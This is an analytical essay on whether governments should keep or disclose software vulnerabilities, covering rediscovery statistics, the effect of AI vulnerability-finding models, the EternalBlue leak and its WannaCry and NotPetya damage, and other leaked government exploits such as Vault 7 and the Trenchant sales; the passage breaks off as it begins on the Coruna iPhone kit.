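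Even the revised figures may be too low for a flaw that a government keeps. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the study mostly covers the time between the first report and the patch. That period can be as short as a week for some open-source projects. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. A retained flaw stays unpatched for much longer, which gives other people more time to find it. The study's records are also incomplete. OpenSSL's list credits only the Google researcher for Heartbleed, so one of the best-known rediscoveries isn't in the data.

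Other features of the data push the figures up. Researchers follow each other's work, and a published flaw in one component leads others to search the same component, so some of the reports counted as independent probably weren't. Flaws that are easy to find also get more duplicate reports. The bug bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

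### Why the figures differ

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. The BUSBY flaws could support working exploits, and about 60% were in closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. The flaws in *Taking Stock* were all in open-source software, and some might have been useless to an attacker.

The studies also covered different kinds of searchers. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and public bug hunters look for different flaws with different methods. Many public researchers use fuzzing, in which a program feeds random data to software until it crashes. Fuzzing often finds different flaws than people find by reading the code. In *Taking Stock*, when a flaw was reported twice, both reports often came from people searching the same program with similar tools.

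RAND's sample is probably closer to a government stockpile, but Herr and colleagues were right to be cautious about this, because nobody outside government knows what a stockpile contains. They also objected that nobody could check RAND's data because it was secret.

### The chance of rediscovery over several years

A small yearly risk adds up. Let *p* be the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given year. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance that the flaw stays secret for *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance of rediscovery is whatever remains:

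chance of rediscovery within *t* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

| Yearly chance (*p*) | Where the figure comes from | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly collision rate | 25% | 44% |
| 13% | RAND's average lifespan of 6.9 years | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | Slightly below the Android rate in *Taking Stock* | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | Illustration | 97% | 99.9% |

The 50% figure is only an illustration, but it matches Healey's 2016 guess that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about 12 months.

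RAND's two results don't agree under this formula. At 5.7% a year, only a quarter of the flaws should have become public within five years, but in the survival analysis about half did. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly chance of about 13%. The results probably differ partly because the collision rate counts flaws of uncertain status and flaws that makers removed by accident as part of the stockpile, while the survival analysis leaves them out. The collision rate is also a median of yearly rates that varied widely. Anyone who uses 5.7% to plan several years ahead will probably underestimate how many flaws become public.

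The 13% is also close to the overall rate of 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. This is partly a coincidence, because the studies count different events and the 12.7% isn't strictly a yearly rate. Still, their findings differ less than their best-known figures suggest.

A stockpile is much more exposed than any one flaw in it. Suppose a government holds 50 flaws, close to Healey's estimate for the United States, and *p* is only 5.7%. Other people will find about three of them in an average year. If the discoveries are independent, there is a 95% chance that they will find at least one in a given year.

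### A rule for keeping or disclosing a flaw

These rates make it possible to write down a simple rule. A government should keep a flaw for another year only while

yearly value of the flaw > (yearly chance of rediscovery + yearly chance of a leak) × harm that would follow

Suppose a flaw is worth 10 units a year to an intelligence agency, an enemy's use of it would do 100 units of harm to the country, and the chance of a leak is 1% a year. If *p* is 5.7%, the expected harm is 6.7 units a year, and the agency should keep the flaw secret. If *p* is 13%, the expected harm is 14 units a year, and the agency should disclose it. The value, harm and leak rate are invented, but the example shows that the choice between RAND's two results can reverse the decision.

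The rule assumes that the value and the harm can be measured in the same units, that whoever finds the flaw will use it to attack, that disclosure prevents the harm, and that the risks stay about the same during the year. Adding the two chances overstates the total, because a flaw can both leak and be rediscovered in the same year, but the error is small when both chances are small.

The assumption about who finds the flaw is the least realistic. If the software's maker finds and patches it, the agency loses a tool and the public gains some safety. Only discovery by an enemy should count towards the harm, and neither study measured that separately. Using the rate of discovery by anyone in the rule makes disclosure look better than it should. Leaving out discoveries that rivals keep secret makes it look worse, and nobody knows which error is larger.

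Disclosure may also prevent less harm than the rule assumes. Ablon and Bogart point out that low rediscovery rates could mean software contains very many flaws. If so, an attacker who loses one can look for another, and each disclosure gives only modest protection. Their report also gives the opposing view that, when the consequences are severe, any chance of an enemy finding the same flaw may be too much. Under the rule, a small chance justifies disclosure only if the harm is very large compared with the flaw's value.

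The harm is the hardest part to estimate, because most flaws would probably cause little damage while a few, such as the one EternalBlue exploited, cause an enormous amount. An average based on ordinary cases would leave out the most damaging ones. The rule also treats each flaw separately, although a single theft can expose a whole stockpile.

### How AI changes the chance of rediscovery

No published study appears to have repeated RAND's or Herr's work since the strongest hacking models arrived, so the best evidence comes from the people who receive bug reports. Lang (2026), a member of Red Hat's cryptography team, wrote on an open-source security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, when the finder and the software's maker keep a flaw quiet. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, said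 the same was happening with the Linux kernel, where duplicate reports arrived in the few days it took to accept a fix. Another participant, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were being reported more than once. That is more than twice the overall rate in *Taking Stock*, which made the same kind of count. If a third were the yearly rate, the chance of rediscovery within five years would be 87%. But this is one developer's impression of one project, and it doesn't separate serious flaws from minor ones, which had more duplicates even in 2017. The reports also cover flaws that people chose to disclose. They show that researchers using models often find the same flaws as each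 other, but it is only an inference that they also find the ones governments are hiding.

There are good reasons to expect that they do. More people can now search for vulnerabilities. The security firm Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models in 2026 and found that half could build working exploits on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. Searchers may also be using more similar methods. If RAND's rate was low partly because private developers and public researchers worked differently, it should rise when both groups give the same few models the same code.

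The time a flaw has already lasted is also a poor guide to how much longer it will stay secret when search methods change. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had lasted 27 years. Anyone who knew about it in 2025 could reasonably have thought that nobody else was likely to find it soon. The formula assumes a constant *p*, but a new model can raise *p* for thousands of old flaws at once.

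Two searches with the same model still don't always find the same flaws. PentesterLab (2026) reported that the security firm Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Separate runs often found different flaws, and for most models three runs together found considerably more than one. A single search is therefore less certain to rediscover a flaw, but a searcher with enough money can run more searches. If one run has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once, by the same formula with runs in place of years.

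Models from different companies can also find the same flaws. *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns* reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each found a FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's Mythos announcement in all three runs. The testers already knew which program contained the flaw, so this was much easier than finding it independently. Still, a government can't assume that a flaw will stay secret just because the strongest model found it first.

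The effect will probably be uneven. Popular open-source programs attract the most searching. The firm Margin Research uses the term "half-day" for a zero-day that someone is likely to find soon because models search the software so heavily. A flaw in an obscure industrial controller may stay secret much longer, especially if few people can get a copy of its software.

The increase may not be permanent either. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find more. Mozilla had a similar experience in 2026, when each round of work with Claude left fewer and subtler bugs. A flaw that has survived several such rounds may be fairly safe from discovery until a better model comes out, although in 2026 the wait has often been only a few months.

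AI also affects the value side of the rule, because a flaw that others will soon find is worth less to an agency planning a long operation. An agency with a model that can quickly find a replacement also gives up less by disclosing a flaw. Both effects favour disclosure in heavily searched software, even if most of the other finders are makers and researchers who mean no harm.

### What Google measured

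Data on real attacks gives a rough check on whether enemies are finding many more zero-days. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group compared vulnerability disclosures and attacks over time. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 different vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*).

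Most of the increase came from N-days. The number of exploited zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, which leaves about 7 N-days a month, compared with 2.5 the year before. August had 22 exploited zero-days, but one month isn't enough to establish a trend. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that Google's researchers thought attackers might find it easier or more efficient to use AI to study patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days.

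That explanation is an inference, since the counts don't show which tools the attackers used. They also miss zero-days that attackers used without getting caught, so they can't rule out that governments are secretly finding more. More disclosures don't necessarily mean more rediscovery, because many of the flaws may be in new or little-used code that no government had searched.

Google also found that half of the vulnerabilities it identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It attributed much of this difference to researchers pointing AI agents at critical systems, so the models may not be better at finding severe flaws in general. A count by the firm VulnCheck, reported by CyberScoop, suggests that attackers don't especially favor flaws found by AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited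 to AI in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. But most of that period came before the strongest models were in wide use, and Google says public data undercounts the flaws that AI finds.

### From patch to attack

Once a vulnerability is disclosed, what matters is the time from the patch to the first attack based on it, rather than the time until someone else rediscovers the flaw. In RAND's data, BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. Mythos Preview built its eight exploits from Firefox patches in about 12 hours, which is far faster, though the two tasks are not the same.

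The work has also become cheap. Xiao and colleagues spent $15,700 on Mythos Preview to get its eight Windows exploits, about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the test as less likely or unlikely to attract attackers, but the model triggered 13 of those 14. Microsoft based its ratings on human attackers, whose time is expensive. A defender who uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait may now leave an exploitable flaw unpatched.

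These are laboratory results, but attackers already move quickly in practice. In one case from February 2026, an AI agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that the average time from patch to exploitation, as measured by the security firm Mandiant, has fallen to minus seven days. The average is negative because it includes zero-days that attackers were using before a patch existed, so it doesn't show how fast attackers can develop an exploit from a patch.

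A faster second clock makes disclosure more dangerous for people who can't update quickly, and the keep-or-disclose rule ignores this danger. The danger gives some support to Levy's argument that silence can sometimes protect users. But keeping a flaw secret usually only postpones the danger, because a patch will come out anyway if someone else finds and reports the flaw. If *p* is 5.7%, the average wait is about 17 years, and the maker may replace the code before then. If *p* is 50%, the average wait is two years, and an enemy may find the flaw first. So the argument for protecting slow updaters through silence gets weaker as rediscovery gets faster.

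How a government discloses a flaw may matter more than it used to. Bagnall argues that when models make it easy to find a flaw by studying its patch, it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time. This is easy for a desktop program that updates itself but much harder for the large cloud systems at his company, where planning upgrades seems to be some engineers' full-time job. An agency that has held a flaw for years could use its head start to help the maker prepare a patch and to warn the operators who need the most time to install it.

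## The EternalBlue leak and what it cost

The NSA once had a head start of this kind with EternalBlue, a Windows exploit it had used for about five years before the Shadow Brokers published it. The agency warned Microsoft in time for a patch to come out a month before publication, but two attacks in 2017 still used EternalBlue to do enormous damage.

### Five years of use

EternalBlue exploits two coding flaws in older versions of Windows, according to CyberScoop. It attacks the server message block protocol, which Windows computers use to share files over a network. The victim doesn't have to open anything, so a program carrying EternalBlue can copy itself from one machine to the next.

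A former official told The Washington Post that the intelligence the NSA gathered with EternalBlue was "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Another said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable. People who used EternalBlue worried about the damage it could do if it got out, and some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft, according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017).

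So people at the agency thought the flaw was very valuable and could do great harm. Techdirt inferred that the NSA nevertheless put it through the VEP only when it could no longer prevent publication. If that is right, the other departments had no say during the years when disclosure would have helped most.

### The Shadow Brokers and the warning to Microsoft

The Shadow Brokers posted their first batch of NSA tools on 13 August 2016. On 31 October they published a list of servers that the agency had supposedly broken into, and on 14 April 2017 they released EternalBlue with several other Windows exploits. The April release was close to 300 megabytes, according to Snopes (2017). It contained ready-to-run exploits and Fuzzbunch, a program for loading them, so attackers could use the exploits without understanding the flaws.

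By then the NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft, but not the public, about the theft. The date of that warning isn't public. Microsoft released its patch on 14 March 2017, 31 days before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Seven months passed between the group's first post and the patch, but the agency may not have known at first that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, and Microsoft needed some time to write and test a fix.

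There was a good reason not to warn the public before the patch existed, since a warning could have told other hackers where to look. That reason was weaker once the patch came out on 14 March. People deciding how soon to install it didn't know that strangers already had a working exploit.

### WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on Friday 12 May 2017, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after EternalBlue was published. It was *ransomware*, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them, and it used EternalBlue to spread by itself. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the British government's independent auditor, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Fortune (2017) reported at least 150 countries. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped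 it from locking any more machines. The damage therefore came from less than a day of spreading, and a more careful attacker would probably have caused much more.

England's National Health Service (NHS) is WannaCry's best-documented victim. The attack affected at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 did not report infections, but many shut down email and other systems as a precaution or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, including 595 family doctors' practices. These counts come from the organisations' own reports and an analysis of internet traffic, and the auditors warned that they might be too low.

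NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. That count left out repeat outpatient appointments, so officials used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. Almost two-thirds of that total is extrapolated. Nobody collected data on cancelled appointments with family doctors. Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals, and trusts cancelled at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient.

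The auditors could not give a financial total because, by October 2017, the NHS had not added up the cost of the cancelled appointments, staff overtime, outside consultants and restoring data. The Department of Health said no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

### NotPetya

NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. It started with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses use. The attackers broke into its update servers and sent out their own code, as SmarterMSP describes. Once inside a network, NotPetya could reach other machines through EternalBlue or with Mimikatz, a program from 2011 that reads passwords from a computer's memory. With the right password, it could get into even a machine that had Microsoft's patch.

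Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers had been among the victims. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks.

Several large companies reported their losses from NotPetya. The first column of figures below is from *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*, a report on how insurers can measure such losses. The second column shows figures from 2017, when some of the companies were still recovering.

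| Company | Reported loss | Figure given in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $870 million | $310 million |
| FedEx (deliveries) | $400 million | $300 million |
| Saint-Gobain (construction) | $384 million | – |
| Maersk (shipping) | $300 million | $200–300 million |
| Mondelez (snacks) | $188 million | – |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $129 million | – |

The companies counted different things at different times. Merck's early figure to investors combined $135 million in lost sales with $175 million in other costs, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. Maersk's figure was a forecast of how much the attack would reduce its results, quoted in CSHub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M*. Fortune later described the same $300 million more narrowly, as the cost of replacing tens of thousands of computers.

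The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion: FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, a large American drug maker and the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania. The drug maker is probably Merck, and if so, the table's figures for just two of these victims total $1.27 billion. The department doesn't explain the difference. Dollar figures also don't capture all the harm at Heritage Valley, which lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

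The best-known estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, which *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* attributes to the White House. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *White House*, the official statement in February 2018 described the damage only as billions of dollars, and no calculation behind the $10 billion appears to be public. The six companies in the table together lost about $2.3 billion, so other victims would have to account for more than three-quarters of the total. That is possible because the attack reached computers in many countries, but the estimate is best treated as a rough official guess.

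The $10 billion total also conflicts with a commonly cited estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, reported in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That would leave $2 billion for the rest of the world, less than those six foreign companies say they lost. ESET was probably measuring infected computers rather than money.

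### Microsoft's complaint and the NSA's defence

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. Smith also accepted that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" for such problems and said customers could not protect themselves without installing updates.

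Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, replied that August in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*. He argued that WannaCry and NotPetya (which he calls Petya) succeeded on networks whose owners had not patched or updated them, and that without these vulnerabilities the attackers would have used others. He added that most of NotPetya's damage came from stolen passwords. He thought that disclosing every vulnerability would disarm only the United States, because neither allies nor enemies would do the same, and that it would lead to deaths.

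Techdirt's *Former NSA Official Argues The Real Problem With Undisclosed Exploits* objected that few people want the government to disclose every flaw, and emptywheel (2017) likewise complained that Ledgett had cast his opponents as absolutists. But Smith's proposal was close to absolute, and Microsoft was the most prominent critic. Ledgett's arguments are a fair answer to Smith, though they don't settle whether the NSA should have kept this particular flaw for five years.

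He also rewrote the missile comparison. In his version, the software industry built the warhead by selling flawed products, customers built the rocket motor by failing to patch, and the ransomware was the guidance system. This version leaves out the NSA's contribution, a reliable exploit that the attackers did not have to write.

### What caused the harm

The evidence is clearest for slow patching. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had sent alerts about Microsoft's patch on 17 March and 28 April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. Properly managed firewalls would also have protected unpatched machines from WannaCry. The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes a statement by Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office,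 who concluded that basic IT security could have prevented the attack.

Ledgett partly blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. emptywheel criticised this emphasis, and the British evidence supports the criticism. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a free patch was available. Only about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still used XP. Some of these were scanners and other medical devices that hospitals couldn't update themselves, and the manufacturers' support was often poor.

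Patching would not have prevented all the disruption. More than half of the affected trusts reported no infection, but many of them shut down systems on their own initiative because they did not receive instructions in time, and the health service had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack.

An earlier case gives Ledgett some support, because it shows that criminals had other tools that could do serious harm. In October 2016, before EternalBlue was public, a ransomware attack on a single trust in northern England led to 2,800 cancelled appointments. WannaCry, however, locked computers at 34 trusts and in many other countries within a day. Other exploits might have replaced EternalBlue in a single break-in, but few could have spread ransomware so widely without any action by the victims.

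His argument is stronger for NotPetya, which could also spread using stolen passwords and had a separate way into Ukrainian companies. The attackers could probably have done great damage without EternalBlue, but it may have helped them steal passwords, because one unpatched machine could supply the password for many patched ones. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the damage depended on each method, so it would be wrong to blame the NSA for the whole $10 billion.

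The leak of the NSA's exploit contributed more to WannaCry than the release of the patch did. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, and Xiao and colleagues list WannaCry among attacks on flaws that vendors had already patched. But WannaCry's creators did not have to work back from the patch, because the NSA's exploit was online for the last 28 of the 59 days between the patch and the attack. No comparable attack took place during the first 31 days, when outsiders had only the patch. A month is too short to prove that the patch alone would not have led to one, and AI models can now work back from a patch to an exploit in hours.

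The theft was so dangerous because the NSA had kept the flaw secret for years. If it had told Microsoft in about 2012, when it apparently began using EternalBlue, attackers could have studied the patch and attacked some people who were slow to update. But by 2017 most Windows machines would have had the patch for years, including many running XP, which Microsoft supported until 2014. Some machines would still have been vulnerable when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Attackers were reportedly using EternalBlue against American cities in 2019, two years after the actual patch, according to Task & Purpose's *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities*.

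The damage can't be divided among these causes in shares that add up to 100%, because WannaCry, at least in the form it took, needed all of them: a flaw that stayed secret for years, a stolen exploit, someone willing to use it and a large number of unpatched machines. Early disclosure, better security at the NSA or prompt patching could each have prevented most of the harm. The NSA controlled the first two, while patching depended on thousands of organisations, some of which could not patch at all.

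The case also shows how much a small risk of theft can matter when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. If a leak would cause $10 billion of harm, a 1% chance of one each year has an expected cost of $100 million a year. Even if EternalBlue accounted for only a tenth of NotPetya's damage, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, without counting WannaCry. The intelligence may have been worth more, but there isn't enough public evidence to compare the two.

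### How the tools got out

Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they obtained the tools. The leading suspect in 2016 was Harold Martin, a former contractor who had worked with the NSA's main hacking unit. Prosecutors accused him of taking about 50 terabytes of data, and in 2019 he pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and received a nine-year sentence. His plea doesn't establish that the leak came through him, a claim Task & Purpose repeats. The Shadow Brokers kept posting signed messages while he was in custody, which suggests he wasn't writing them, though someone could have copied the tools from him earlier.

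Others have suspected a different insider, while Edward Snowden thought the circumstances pointed to Russia and that the tools came from a server the NSA had used for its attacks. Dave Aitel, a former NSA employee who had argued against routine disclosure, said in 2019 that perhaps only the Russians knew who was responsible, and that even Russia's involvement was uncertain.

Each explanation would need a different remedy. Tighter limits on what employees can copy might stop an insider but wouldn't protect tools that operators leave on a server abroad. The NSA may know which of these happened, but outsiders don't, so they can't tell whether the agency has fixed the weakness or how likely another theft is.

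## How other government exploits escaped

It is still unclear how EternalBlue got out, but there is better evidence about several other escapes. Exploits have escaped government control in at least three ways: employees have stolen them, targets have copied the exploits used against them, and buyers have passed them on to people the developers never meant to have them. A single escape can combine these, for example when an insider sells a stolen exploit to a broker who resells it.

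### The theft of the CIA's Vault 7 files

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, began releasing CIA files about hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The files came from Joshua Schulte, who wrote such tools at the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016 and for a time also administered one of the developers' servers.

Schulte's managers nearly stopped him, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. In March 2016 they moved him to another branch after disputes with a colleague. In April he used his administrator powers to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The centre noticed, warned him and ordered the transfer of administrator rights from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On the evening of 20 April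 he used it to copy the centre's development archive from the backups, and then deleted hundreds of log files.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) puts much of the blame on the agency. The centre hadn't separated most of its hacking tools from one another, staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on portable drives. The network also didn't record what its users did, so the task force could say only that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Yet the network met all the agency's security requirements at the time, which means the requirements themselves were too weak to prevent the theft.

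Stronger protection for the folder holding the finished versions of the tools may have limited the damage. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have those versions, partly because of this protection and because the folder, at several terabytes, was harder to copy. This remains uncertain because prosecutors later said that Schulte had stolen the entire archive.

The CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it, ten and a half months later. If a foreign government had received the files and kept quiet, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

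The Justice Department says the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff and sources at risk. But Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) calls the leak largely inconsequential because most of the documents were manuals for old tools. Both could be right, because a manual can ruin an operation by helping a target recognise the CIA's methods, without giving criminals a working exploit.

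Nothing like WannaCry followed, but in October 2022 the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 caught unidentified attackers using a program adapted from the leaked source code of Hive, the system the CIA used to control its malware. This was the first Hive variant the firm's researchers had caught, according to Cybersecurity Help's *New backdoor based on leaked CIA’s Hive spyware spotted in the wild*. The attackers still needed a flaw in another company's product to get in, because Hive is not an exploit.

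A jury convicted Schulte of the theft in July 2022, more than six years after it happened. His 40-year sentence also covers crimes involving images of child sexual abuse.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells exploits to the United States and its close allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that over three years Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, including periodic payments for follow-on support. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer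 $35 million.

That loss figure has a weak basis. Zero Day reports that it came from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Prosecutors wanted him to repay all of it. In May 2026, after Trenchant and L3Harris submitted sealed evidence of their losses, the court ordered him to pay them $10 million, on top of $1.3 million in restitution he already owed. Because the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell how the court arrived at $10 million. Both figures cover the companies' losses, not any harm to the governments that relied on the tools or to people attacked with them.

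Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which is a strong defence against outside hackers but not against authorised users. Williams told the FBI he had carried the material out of offices in Washington and Sydney on a portable hard drive. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on court documents, dates his first contract to April 2022. Trenchant didn't learn that a foreign broker had some of its code until October 2024, when someone, probably the FBI, told the company.

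Williams became general manager that same month and oversaw the company's investigation, which found no breach of the secure network except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant dismissed another employee, who later called himself a scapegoat. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams sold the Russians another tool for $500,000. He confessed in August. Prosecutors have not accused Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

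Much less is known about who used the tools. Williams recognised that a South Korean broker had some of his code, but he kept selling. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* quotes Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, as saying that attackers had "likely" used the exploits against many victims. She named no victims, and the court documents don't identify the tools. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, that Williams had chosen the ones he thought least harmful, and that there was no evidence he knew the Russian government would get them. The last point is hard to believe, because the broker he sold to openly advertised that government as a customer.

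On the day of the sentencing, the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identified the buyer as Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero. The State Department and the Treasury both imposed sanctions, which were the first under a law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. The sanctions generally bar Americans from doing business with the firm and freeze any property it has under American jurisdiction. They may discourage other sellers, but they can't recover the stolen tools. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the Treasury as saying that Operation Zero had sold those tools to "at least one unauthorized user".

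The case led some activists to ask whether private companies should develop exploits for governments at all. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, argues that governments have no realistic alternative. Many agencies are too small to build their own exploits, and larger agencies have reasons not to share. The NSA wants its methods to stay secret for years, whereas the FBI may have to defend them in court. Uren would prefer stricter personnel security at the contractors. Vault 7 partly supports him, because it shows that an agency's own programmers can be just as dangerous as contractors' staff. Still, every additional organisation that holds an exploit adds people who could steal it.

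### Exploits that targets copied

An agency can also lose an exploit by using it. The agency has to send something to the target's computer, and a target who is watching the network can record the attack and learn from it.

This is probably how a Chinese hacking group called Buckeye, or APT3, got hold of an NSA exploit. *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the American security firm Symantec, found that the group had used tools from the "Equation Group", the name researchers give to hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. The earliest attack it found was on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Both came months before the Shadow Brokers published anything, so the group can't have got the tools from the public leak.

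Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the exploit from recorded network traffic. It found less support for the theories that the group had broken into a poorly secured NSA server or that an insider had helped. In *UPSynergy*, a study for the security firm Check Point, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) found more evidence of copying from traffic. Buckeye's program contained arbitrary values that looked copied from a recording. Buckeye had also found a second zero-day to make the attack work on newer versions of Windows. The NSA had already solved that problem in another way, so Buckeye would hardly have needed its own solution if it had the NSA's tool. This evidence is circumstantial but consistent. Lechtik and Grossman thought the recording probably came from a Chinese computer that the NSA had attacked.

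The copy remained in use for years. Symantec traced it to attacks in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam in 2017 that were probably meant to steal information. Microsoft patched the flaw the NSA had used that March, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members of Buckeye in November, but someone was still using the program in September 2018. Microsoft didn't patch Buckeye's own zero-day until March 2019, and someone built a new version of the program eleven days later.

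In another case, the Chinese group APT31 apparently had the NSA's files themselves. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), also from Check Point, describes an exploit that gives an attacker who is already on a Windows machine full control of it. The NSA had its version by 2013. APT31 copied it in 2014 and used the copy, which Check Point named Jian, from at least 2015. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught it and told Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. Lockheed Martin's role suggests that the target may have been American.

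Itkin and Cohen found that Jian collected details about the victim's version of Windows but never used them, which made sense only if that code was left over from a larger set of tools. They searched for other programs with the same distinctive table of settings and found the NSA files that the Shadow Brokers had published. This is strong evidence that Jian is a copy, but weaker evidence of how APT31 got the original, which could have come from a machine that the NSA had attacked or from one of the NSA's own servers.

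Jian also complicates the evidence on rediscovery. When Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31 in 2017, it looked like a zero-day that Chinese hackers had found themselves. Almost four years later, Itkin and Cohen showed that it was a copy. Other apparent rediscoveries may also be leaks. The people under attack are no better off either way, but an agency has more control over leaks. It can't stop a rival from searching the same software, but it can make leaks less likely by using an exploit less often, or only against targets that are unlikely to notice.

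### How Coruna spread

Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones. Its 23 exploits form five complete chains. Opening a malicious web page is enough to compromise a vulnerable phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), published on 3 March, describes how the kit passed between three very different users within a year.

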